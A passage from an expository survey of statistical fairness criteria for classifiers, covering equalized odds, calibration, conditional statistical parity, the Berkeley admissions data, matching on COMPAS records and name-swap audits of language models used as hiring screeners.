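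Suppose a classifier puts group 1 at (0.1, 0.9) and group 2 at (0.2, 0.7). It makes fewer errors of both kinds in group 1, and group 2's parallelogram lies entirely inside group 1's. The shared region therefore has corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0.7), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.3). As before, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 are qualified in group 1 and 300 in group 2. Refusing everyone makes 900 mistakes, accepting everyone makes 1,100, and the point (0.8, 0.3) gives 1,510. Group 2's current point, (0.2, 0.7), gives 490, so it is the best common point if all mistakes are equally bad.

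To move group 1 there, the bank solves

0.1 k₁ + 0.9 k₀ = 0.2

0.9 k₁ + 0.1 k₀ = 0.7

The solution is k₁ = 0.7625 and k₀ = 0.1375. In group 1, the bank keeps a random 76.25% of its acceptances and reverses a random 13.75% of its refusals. It leaves its decisions for group 2 unchanged.

| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 540 of 600 | 420 of 600 | 210 of 300 |
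| Unqualified, accepted | 40 of 400 | 80 of 400 | 140 of 700 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 260 | 230 |

The lottery gives group 1 worse service without benefiting group 2. About 128 qualified members of group 1 lose their loans, while about 50 people who will default receive loans. Requiring only TPR parity would do less damage, because the bank could keep 77.8% of its acceptances in group 1 and reverse no refusals. This would lower the group's TPR to 70% without any new loans to people who will default.

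The result also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the bank. If a default costs six times as much as turning away a good borrower, the best common point is (0, 0), which means the bank lends to nobody.

The adjustment can help one group when neither parallelogram contains the other. If group 1 is at (0.1, 0.6) and group 2 at (0.3, 0.9), the best common point is about (0.22, 0.65), again counting all mistakes equally. The bank reaches it by reversing 13% of group 1's refusals and keeping 72% of group 2's acceptances. The acceptance rate for qualified members rises by five percentage points in group 1 but falls by 25 in group 2.

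Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly by pointing to the incentive it creates. In the example with 490 mistakes, the bank can improve its decisions about group 1 only by predicting better for group 2. If better data moved group 2 to (0.15, 0.8), the bank could move group 1 there too, and the total number of mistakes would fall to 345. The incentive is strong even when group 2 is small, because poor predictions for a few applicants limit how well the bank can treat everyone else. However, group 2 benefits only if the bank responds by collecting better data, and the bank could instead escape the constraint by no longer serving group 2.

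Even after the lottery, equal rates do not give qualified applicants equal chances of a loan. A qualified applicant's chance is 100% or zero in group 2 and 76.25% or 13.75% in group 1, depending on the classifier's original output. For this reason, Castro and Loi argue in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that criteria of this kind do not follow from Broome's principle of fairness. They are responding to the philosopher Sune Holm, who had tried to derive the criteria from that principle.

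### Scores and randomised thresholds

If the classifier applies a threshold to a score, the bank can change the threshold as well as change outputs at random. Each threshold gives a different point on the graph. As the threshold falls, the bank accepts more people of both kinds, and the group's point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along a path called the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

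A score satisfies equalized odds if every threshold gives all the groups the same true and false positive rates. Sometimes the groups have the same ROC curve but reach each point on it at different thresholds. This happens if a credit score is accurate for group 1 but 20 points too low for everyone in group 2, and the groups are otherwise alike. Using a separate threshold for each group then equalizes the rates. Separate thresholds also work where two different curves cross, although the crossing point may be a bad one for the bank.

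Otherwise, the bank needs randomness, as Hardt and colleagues found when they applied equalized odds to credit scores. Suppose that an ordinary threshold puts group 2 at (0.2, 0.7), and that group 1 has these rates:

| Threshold for group 1 | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 10% | 60% |
| 670 | 20% | 75% |
| 640 | 30% | 80% |

No single threshold puts group 1 at (0.2, 0.7), because its curve passes above that point. But the bank can randomly apply a threshold of either 700 or 640 to each member of group 1. If both thresholds are equally likely, the group's rates average (0.2, 0.7). Everyone in group 1 who scores above 700 gets a loan, nobody below 640 does, and people in between have a 50% chance. The bank ignores part of what it knows about group 1 so that its error rates are the same for both groups.

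A bank can reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal by choosing randomly between two thresholds. The groups can therefore have the same FPR and TPR only at points on or below every group's curve, so the lowest curve at a given FPR determines the highest TPR they can share. TPR parity alone doesn't require randomization if the curves are continuous, because each group then has a threshold that gives the required TPR.

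Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting an ideal score afterwards works as well as building equalized odds into the classifier from the start. If R is the true probability that Y = 1 given X and A, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a lower expected loss than the best one the bank can derive from R and A. If no error has a loss above 1, using an imperfect score adds an expected loss per person of at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference between the imperfect and ideal scores' TPRs or FPRs, at any threshold and in any group. If d is one percentage point, the added loss is at most about 0.028.

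This guarantee is only relative to other classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, so the adjusted classifier can be much worse than the original. Hardt and colleagues advise collecting better features and more data before adjusting a classifier this way. The method also uses each person's group in the decision. For a US employer, separate thresholds by race or sex would conflict with the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

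Another objection is that the method treats similar people differently. Two members of group 1 who both score 670 can get different decisions, and a member of group 2 with the same score is subject to a different rule. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) show that such adjustments conflict with treating similar individuals alike when a person's chance of a positive decision jumps at particular scores. In group 1, that chance jumps from 0 to 50% at 640 and from 50% to 100% at 700.

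### Two causal stories with the same data

Hardt and colleagues also describe an important limit of their own criterion. They construct two scenarios in which the label, the group and the score have the same joint distribution, but the score seems unfair in one and fair in the other.

In Scenario I, the bank knows two things about each applicant. X₁ is a marker of group, such as the language spoken at home, and equals +1 for everyone in group 1 and −1 for everyone in group 2. X₂ summarizes the applicant's financial activity. In both groups, it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for people who will repay and on −1 for people who will not. The base rate of repayment is 88% in group 1 and 12% in group 2. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, which is raised or lowered according to the language the applicant speaks at home. The best score that satisfies equalized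 odds is X₂ alone.

In Scenario II, the bank knows only the applicant's wealth, X₃. Group 1 is richer on average. The probability of repaying depends on wealth and nothing else:

P(Y = 1 ∣ X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The most accurate score is X₃. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank has to subtract 1 from every score in group 1 and add 1 to every score in group 2.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that the two scenarios match exactly. With a threshold of zero, both give these results:

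| Score | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | FPR, group 1 | FPR, group 2 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 97.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Best with equalized odds | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The most accurate score badly fails equalized odds in both scenarios. In Scenario I, this failure seems to indicate a real problem. Two applicants with the same financial record, X₂ = 0.5, get different answers because they speak different languages at home, and equalized odds stops the bank from doing this.

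In Scenario II, the same correction is much harder to defend. The bank refuses an applicant from group 1 with X₃ = 0.5, who has a 73% chance of repaying, but accepts an applicant from group 2 with X₃ = −0.5, who has a 27% chance. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and think it can be reasonable as a kind of affirmative action, because it moves the burden of uncertain predictions from the disadvantaged group to the bank.

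No test, including calibration, can distinguish the scenarios if it uses only the label, the group and the score. The most accurate score is calibrated in both scenarios, so a bank that marks applicants down for the language they speak at home would pass a calibration test.

Access to the features helps only if one knows what they mean. Since X₃ can equal X₁ + X₂, a single data set can contain all three features and fit both scenarios. An investigator has to know, or assume, whether wealth determines repayment or merely combines a financial record with a marker of group membership. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a failure of equalized odds as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

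### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equalized odds is not a requirement of fairness at all. His argument relies on the example of the coins and the two rooms. He considers eleven statistical criteria and asks whether an algorithm that violates them must be unfair to people because of their group. The argument has four premises:

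1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. An algorithm that reads the chance of heads on each person's coin, uses it as the score, and predicts heads when it is above 50% is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
3. This algorithm can violate ten of the eleven criteria at once, even when the base rates are equal.
4. It cannot violate calibration, because in either room a coin with a score of 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads.

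Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, and that only calibration may be.

He supports the second premise by pointing out that the algorithm ignores rooms and uses the one fact that matters. The label on a coin is not a proxy for a room, since chance put people there, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. The two rooms bear out the third premise, since other quantities differ between them as well as the FPR and TPR:

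| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Correct predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score when the coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden argues that the example would still be fair if prizes and penalties depended on the predictions, since nobody would be treated differently because of their room. He also gives a version without coins. Suppose a calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults or crimes from real features, even features that people have because of past injustice, and the people are assigned to two rooms at random. Depending on who goes where, the algorithm may violate the same ten criteria, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

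The argument refutes the claim that unequal error rates between any two groups make an algorithm unfair, but not a claim limited to groups such as races and sexes, because rooms are not groups of that kind. Loi and colleagues already limit their principle to socially salient groups. Hedden acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not affect people's features or behaviour, but he thinks a single counterexample is enough because he is looking for criteria that fairness always requires.

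Hedden also limits his conclusion, allowing that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness and that a fair algorithm can be part of an unjust system. He advises fixing each problem where it arises. If congestion charges are hard on poor drivers, a city can keep the charges and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate risk score but change the threshold for detention, or a government could reform the policing that led to the arrests. He accepts that this is often politically impossible, and that changing the algorithm may then be the best available option.

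### Grant's defence of equalized odds

The philosopher David Gray Grant argues that fair procedure requires a revised form of equalized odds. One of his cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resembles Castro's example of free counselling: a higher FPR among Black inmates seems unfair when a positive prediction leads to prison, but not when it leads to helpful services. Hedden can accept both judgments by saying that the decision to imprison is unfair but the prediction is not. The case therefore supports testing error rates when an institution makes decisions, but it does not show that Hedden is wrong about predictions.

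Grant's other argument concerns what he calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, even when they would do well. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who is certain to repay a loan may have no way to prove it.

This can happen with the same figures as in Hedden's rooms. Suppose a bank has 20 applicants from a rich neighbourhood, with the same scores as the people in room A, and 20 from a poor one, with the same scores as those in room B. In each neighbourhood, ten applicants are certain to repay and ten are certain to default. The bank refuses one of the ten good borrowers in the rich neighbourhood and four of the ten in the poor one. The scores are calibrated, and every rate is the same as with the coins. But the scores in the poor neighbourhood are close to 50% because the bank has little information about the applicants there,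 not because they are borderline cases. The four good borrowers it refuses there are as reliable as the nine it accepts in the rich neighbourhood, so they have a reasonable complaint. Nobody in room B has this complaint, since the algorithm's scores reflect everything that anyone could know about their coins.

Grant revises the criterion to separate these cases. In his version, whether someone is qualified is already settled when the institution decides. A coin's bias is settled by then, though how it will land is not, so the qualified people in Hedden's rooms are those whose coins have more than a 50% chance of heads. The algorithm classifies all of them correctly, so it satisfies the revised criterion. The bank with thin records does not satisfy it, because its good borrowers are already certain to repay.

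This answers Hedden's example but makes the criterion much harder to test. An auditor cannot calculate the revised error rates from loan records, which show whether each person repaid (the equivalent of how each coin landed) but not how likely they were to repay. Grant accepts that people may be unable to tell for certain whether a procedure is fair. He also leaves open why fairness requires equalized odds. His argument relies on judgments about cases, so someone who judges the cases differently has little reason to accept it.

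### "People are not coins"

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's argument for coins but deny that it applies to most machine learning. One can measure a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times and count the crimes, so it has to rely on what other defendants did. The makers of COMPAS used data from thousands of defendants. Likewise, to estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers might follow 1,000 other people of that age and record how many die of it in that time.

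Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. A car insurer could base a driver's premium on the driver's own accidents or on those of other people of similar age and sex. The second method can make a careful driver pay more because others were careless. Many philosophers hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a doctor in an emergency should use statistics about other patients if this makes the patient more likely to survive.

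If this is right, predictions from other people's data need a justification that predictions about coins do not. That justification might be valid only if the harm from errors is proportionate across groups, and equalized odds might be the right measure of proportion. Viganò and colleagues conclude only that Hedden has given data scientists no reason to rule this out, and they do not claim to have shown that it is true.

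The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts the distinction, because judging people on individual evidence also relies on generalizations. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalizing from a person's own past is different from generalizing from other people's behaviour. In practice, the two are hard to separate. An insurer that looks only at a driver's own accidents still needs to know how well past accidents predict future ones, which it normally learns from other drivers.

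A more serious problem is that Hedden's argument does not depend on using data from only one person. Fleisher's example of coins from the same batch suggests this, and so does Hedden's version without coins. In that version, the algorithm can learn from thousands of borrowers, and random assignment to rooms can still produce unequal error rates without unfairness. Viganò and colleagues could answer that this algorithm is already questionable because it judges people by what others did. But each borrower would have that complaint individually, and equal error rates between groups would not remove it. A careful driver who pays for other people's accidents is no better off if careful drivers of the other sex pay just as often. Viganò and colleagues still need to explain why a wrong done to individuals should call for a comparison between groups.

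### Whether calibration is necessary

Hedden argues briefly for calibration. If a score is uncalibrated, he writes, the same score indicates different risks for different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people of two races, two ages and both sexes. Among people with this score, 80% of each race and 80% of each age group have the predicted outcome, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the share is 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her risk seems to be 80% based on her race or age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three. Calibration by race does not determine which figure to use.

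Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because we can always group together the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong. Checking more groups can make scores more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that a given score indicates the same risk for any two people. Hu objects to the usual reason for ranking calibration above other criteria, though she does not conclude that calibration is worthless. She thinks the mistake comes partly from examples in which people have no features except a room. Equalized odds has a similar weakness, since equal error rates by race do not ensure equal error rates by age or sex.

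Hedden's own method can also be used to argue against calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee satisfies equalized odds, but its PPV is much lower for women than for men. If the committee is fair, equal PPV is not necessary for fairness, and neither is calibration if one treats the verdict as a two-valued score. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) uses another case that satisfies equalized odds to argue that equal PPV is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

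A defender of calibration could say that the committee should report how likely each applicant is to be qualified. To do this accurately, however, it would have to give a woman a lower probability than a man with the same verdict. Hedden considers a similar case with unlabelled coins. Every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance, so scores can be calibrated only if they take into account which room each person is in. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden would keep calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022) instead argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that a lack of calibration is unfair in some contexts and not in others.

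## Conditioning on qualifications or other attributes

Equalized odds holds the true label fixed, which nobody knows at the time of the decision. A bank or university can instead hold fixed something it already knows, such as applicants' incomes or the departments they apply to. Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates among people who share a chosen set of attributes, L, that count as legitimate grounds for the decision:

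P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ L = l, A = a) is the same for every group a, at every value l

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) credits this definition to Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, who in 2013 wanted to separate the part of a gap that such attributes explain from illegal discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a pretrial system that detains Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at the same rate. An auditor can check this without waiting to see who reoffends.

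### Between statistical parity and ignoring group

If L is empty, the criterion is statistical parity. If L contains every input, any rule that ignores group satisfies the criterion. If L contains only some of the inputs, a rule can ignore group and still fail it.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants. In group 1, 500 applicants have high incomes, and 400 of those live in the north of the city. In group 2, 300 have high incomes, and 60 of those live in the north.

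| The bank lends to | Selection rates | Rates among high earners | Statistical parity | Parity given income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners in the north | 40%, 6% | 80%, 20% | Fails | Fails |
| All high earners | 50%, 30% | 100%, 100% | Fails | Holds |
| A random 40% of applicants | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% | Holds | Holds |

None of these rules uses group membership. The rule that lends only in the north fails parity given income because, among people with the same income, more of group 1 live there. The rule that lends to all high earners passes, though it leaves a 20-point gap between the groups' overall lending rates because their incomes differ.

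The definition no longer catches proxies if L is too broad. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) classifies every feature of a person as either protected or legitimate. Neighbourhood would then count as legitimate, and the bank that lends only in the north would satisfy the definition. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid this by limiting L to some of the inputs.

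A decision-maker can enforce the criterion by changing decisions separately at each value of L. Kamiran and colleagues call their version "local massaging". If, among defendants with no prior convictions, a court detains 30 of 100 Black defendants and 10 of 100 white defendants, the method changes decisions so that the court detains 20 from each group, which keeps the total at 40. For a court designing a new rule, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying the criterion generally has a separate risk threshold for each combination of group and L. A white defendant with two convictions might face a different threshold from a Black defendant with two, and also from a white defendant with none. The criterion can therefore require a court to take race into account, even though it permits unequal overall rates.

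### Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973

In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap far too large to be chance. The statistician Peter Bickel and two Berkeley colleagues, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell, looked for the departments responsible and found few with a significant bias against women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

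| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but a much lower rate overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the parts. It happens here because 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. Each sex's overall rate is an average of its departmental rates, weighted by where its members applied:

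men: 0.31 × 62% + 0.21 × 63% + 0.12 × 37% + 0.15 × 33% + 0.07 × 28% + 0.14 × 6% ≈ 45%

women: 0.06 × 82% + 0.01 × 68% + 0.32 × 34% + 0.20 × 35% + 0.21 × 24% + 0.19 × 7% ≈ 30%

Freedman and colleagues remove the effect of where people applied by averaging the departments' admission rates with the same weights for both sexes. Each department's weight is its share of all 4,526 applicants. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of the four-point gap comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both averages are about 33%.

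Enforcing conditional statistical parity can also widen an overall gap. If every department in these data had admitted men and women at its own combined rate, about 15 places would have moved from women to men, mostly because of department A. The gap across the six departments would have grown from 14.2 to 15.6 percentage points.

### Whether department excuses the gap

The gap in admission rates arises arithmetically because men and women applied to different departments. Whether that justifies the gap depends on why they applied to different departments and on who is being judged.

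Holding department fixed is most justified when judging the admissions committees. Each committee chose among its own applicants and had no control over who applied. If a committee admitted 34% of women and 37% of men, the fact that another department had more places is not evidence that this committee treated women badly.

The case for holding department fixed is weaker for the university as a whole, because the university influences how many students each department can take. Women were a majority of the applicants to departments C and E, which admitted 35% and 25% of all their applicants, while department A admitted 64%. A university could create such a pattern by giving less money to fields that women prefer, even if no committee preferred men, and holding department fixed would hide this.

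Bickel and colleagues thought women had applied to crowded fields because upbringing and schooling had steered them away from the mathematics that less competitive departments tended to require, not simply because they preferred those fields. If so, the cause of the gap lay mostly outside Berkeley's admissions offices. Whether the gap is still objectionable depends on whether universities are responsible for not passing on earlier injustice or only for judging applicants fairly.

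Even judging whether the committees were fair requires an assumption about the applicants, because the table doesn't include grades or test scores. If weaker women had been discouraged from applying to department A, and those who did apply were unusually strong, a fair committee would have admitted them at a higher rate than men. The women's 82% admission rate could then reflect fair treatment, or even bias against women, rather than a preference for them.

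### Attributes that carry discrimination

At Berkeley the applicants chose their departments, but a firm that assigns people to jobs can produce the same statistical pattern by discriminating. Suppose it hires 100 men and 100 equally qualified women, and puts 80 of the men but only 20 of the women into sales and the rest into clerical jobs. It later promotes half of the sales staff and a tenth of the clerical staff, regardless of sex. Men's promotion rate is 42% and women's is 18%, but the rates are equal within each job. An audit that compares men and women in the same job will miss the discrimination, because it happened when the firm assigned the jobs.

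Leaving out an attribute can mislead too. Ritov and colleagues discuss a finding by the American Civil Liberties Union that Black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. They object that the comparison does not adjust for how many people in each group used cannabis, which could account for some of the difference. Holding cannabis use fixed seems reasonable, since it is what the law punished. But if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily for no good reason, also holding fixed the number of patrols in a person's neighbourhood would hide the unequal enforcement that the comparison was meant to detect.

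Education is harder to classify than patrols. It can help people do a job well, but it can also reflect unequal schooling. A comparison that holds education fixed ignores the unequal schooling, while one that leaves it out counts a real difference in skill as discrimination by the employer.

These judgments give a lot of power to whoever chooses L. An employer that sees a gap between groups can add attributes to L until the gap shrinks. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that the criterion gives decision-makers a way to "game the system". A critic can make the gap look larger by leaving out a relevant qualification. Fixing L before anyone sees the results would prevent both, but it would not show which attributes are legitimate.

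### Legal tests

One test, from US employment law, is whether a requirement is a business necessity. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* failed it, whereas a welding test for welders would normally pass. This standard is more demanding than conditional statistical parity, which does not require L to predict anything. For example, a bank that lent to every golfer and no one else would satisfy conditional statistical parity if L were whether an applicant plays golf.

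The strictness of the legal test depends on how courts and agencies interpret necessity. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 interpretation would let employers justify more gaps.

EU law uses a proportionality test to decide whether a requirement that disadvantages one group is justified. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* gives the example of an employer that requires applicants to be taller than 180 cm, which excludes far more women than men. This is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it has a legitimate and sufficiently important aim, that the requirement is necessary to achieve it, and that no less harmful means would work. A warehouse might want tall staff to reach high shelves, but buying ladders would be a less harmful way to achieve that.

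Both tests exclude irrelevant requirements well, but they help less with an attribute that is relevant because of past injustice. If unequal schools leave one group with fewer trained engineers, a firm that needs engineers can normally justify requiring the training. Anyone who accepts the argument from unjust "life's bias" may still think the gap should be remedied, even though the law permits the requirement.

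### Permitted causal pathways

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, classify the routes that connect group membership to a decision, instead of classifying attributes. A direct effect occurs when the decision responds to group membership. An indirect effect passes through something that group membership influences, such as education. A spurious effect comes from a factor that is correlated with group membership but not caused by it, which might include age or postcode. The overall gap in selection rates can be divided among these three effects.

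Someone then decides which causal routes from group to prediction count as business necessity. The other routes must contribute nothing to the gap in predictions between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim also require that, along each permitted route, group has the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome.

For example, suppose that being in group 1 raises the probability of repaying a loan by six percentage points through work experience and by four through family wealth. If the bank may consider experience but not family wealth, its predictions may differ between the groups by six points because of experience and not at all because of wealth. A score that exaggerated the importance of experience and produced a nine-point difference would fail. It would still satisfy conditional statistical parity, because people with the same experience would get the same score in both groups.

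The method leads to statistical parity if no route is permitted. If every route is permitted, the predictions must reproduce all the real differences between the groups, so the method leads to calibration. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore see the two criteria as ends of a spectrum, and the set of permitted routes determines where the method falls between them.

This makes the disagreement over Berkeley more precise. Both sides can agree that sex should have no direct effect on admission but disagree about whether to permit an indirect effect through choice of department. The method does not resolve this disagreement, and Plečko and Bareinboim leave the decision to social consensus and the law.

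The calculations also require a correct causal diagram and, normally, the assumption that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables. At Berkeley, mathematical preparation might have affected both which departments people applied to and whether they got in. Without data on it, an analyst could mistake its effect for a direct effect of sex.

A broader objection is that satisfying a formal criterion may not serve the aims behind it. In a college admissions example, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) finds that several popular criteria would produce a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could get by pursuing diversity and preparation directly. One prominent criterion would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

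### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a measure for European courts that leaves the choice of attributes to judges. Among people who share the attributes R, they compare two shares:

A_R = the protected group's share of those who get the benefit

D_R = the protected group's share of those who do not

Conditional demographic disparity exists if D_R is greater than A_R. If women make up a larger share of the rejected than of the admitted, their rejection rate must be above average. The two shares are therefore equal at every R exactly when conditional statistical parity holds. The two criteria differ mainly in how they are used, because Wachter and colleagues want courts to see the size of the disparity and not just a pass or a fail.

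Their proposal is partly a response to a weaker test that they find in European case law, under which a decision fails if the protected group makes up a majority of the people it disadvantages. This test works tolerably when the groups are of equal size, as in many early sex discrimination cases, but it gives small minorities very little protection. Suppose a company with 100 white employees and 10 Black employees makes a decision that disadvantages all 10 Black employees. The decision would pass the test if it also disadvantaged 10 white employees, who are only a tenth of the white staff.

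The measures give different results on the Berkeley data. Women were 46% of the rejected applicants across the six departments, so the majority test finds no discrimination. They were only 32% of those admitted, a clear disparity before conditioning. Wachter and colleagues calculate women's shares within each department and average them, weighting by the number of applicants. The averages are 42% of the admitted and 40% of the rejected, a slight advantage for women.

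An average like this can hide departments with opposite biases. But checking every possible subgroup will turn up some disparities by chance. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a subgroup alone only if there was reason to suspect bias before anyone looked at the statistics. They also warn that in a system covering millions of people, a trivial disparity can be statistically significant, so courts should consider the size of the difference.

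The measure does not determine whether a disparity is illegal, because judges still have to decide which attributes to condition on, how large a gap is acceptable and whether the defendant can justify it. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they do not want software developers to settle these matters by default. But a company auditing its own system before any lawsuit has to guess what a court would decide.

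### Matching people before comparing error rates

A fairness criterion can also condition on both legitimate attributes and the true label. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) proposes doing this with matching, a method for making observational data more like a controlled experiment. An auditor selects people from each group so that the relevant attributes have the same distribution in both groups and compares error rates in the matched samples.

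Beigang's earlier example of an algorithm that makes more mistakes about young people illustrates this. Suppose that in each of two ethnic groups, half of young people and a fifth of older people reoffend, and that an algorithm labels all young people and no older people high-risk. Group 1 has 600 young and 400 older members, and group 2 has 300 young and 700 older members.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Each group after matching |
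|---|---|---|---|
| Young, older | 600, 400 | 300, 700 | 300, 400 |
| FPR | 300/620 = 48% | 150/710 = 21% | 150/470 = 32% |
| TPR | 300/380 = 79% | 150/290 = 52% | 150/230 = 65% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Before matching, the algorithm has equal PPVs but badly fails equalized odds. In the matched samples, it satisfies both criteria. Beigang argues that the two criteria no longer conflict when the groups are perfectly matched, so a fair algorithm passes both and an unfair one fails both.

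Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried this on ProPublica's COMPAS data. They started with 8,732 records and built several matched samples. In one, each white defendant was paired with a Black defendant of the same sex and age, with the same number of prior convictions and the same charge. Another used the same attributes but grouped ages and convictions into three bands each. The gaps between Black and white defendants, in percentage points, were:

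| Sample | FPR gap | TPR gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, unmatched | 22.4 | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| Pairs with the same age and number of convictions | 8.4 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Pairs in the same age and conviction bands | 12.5 | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| Battery charges, unmatched | 16.1 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| Battery charges, matched by deleting records | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

Matching reduced the gaps in error rates but did not remove them, and Black defendants had a higher FPR in every sample. Honenberger and colleagues conclude that this strengthens the evidence against COMPAS under equalized odds. But COMPAS uses many more facts than the four they matched on, and the others may explain some of the remaining gap. The PPV gap grew in the sample matched by bands, so the two criteria did not always move together, although the theory predicts they would for perfect matches.

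The matched samples also differ in makeup from the full data. In the most closely matched sample, 51% of defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times. An algorithm could treat people with close counterparts in the other group fairly and still treat the rest badly.

Beigang's proposal has the same basic weakness as conditional statistical parity, which is that someone has to choose the attributes. Matching on prior convictions assumes they are a fair basis for comparing defendants. If biased policing produced some of those convictions, the matched comparison leaves out part of the injustice that concerned COMPAS's critics at ProPublica.

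### Swapping names on résumés

Résumé audits condition on the entire résumé except the name, which determines the applicant's apparent identity. An auditor writes a résumé, makes a copy with a different name, and checks whether the two get the same answer. Because the auditor creates the pairs, the two applicants cannot differ in some unrecorded qualification, as men and women at Berkeley might have. Any consistent difference in the answers must therefore come from the name.

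The same design limits what an audit can find. If a screening program ignores names but rejects everyone with a gap in employment, it treats both résumés in a pair the same way. It then passes the audit even if it rejects far more women than men among real applicants. In June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Passing a name-swapping test would not disprove such claims, since the software could disadvantage a group through other parts of a résumé.

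In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 large language models in this way. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave each model one applicant at a time and instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

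Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer, in the 2023 release, was yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so the yes rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing many models. The other four showed no clear gap.

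A similar test for sex covered 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the others favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage reversed the bias, but their experiment did not test this. The comparison between generations also relies on a single model from 2023.

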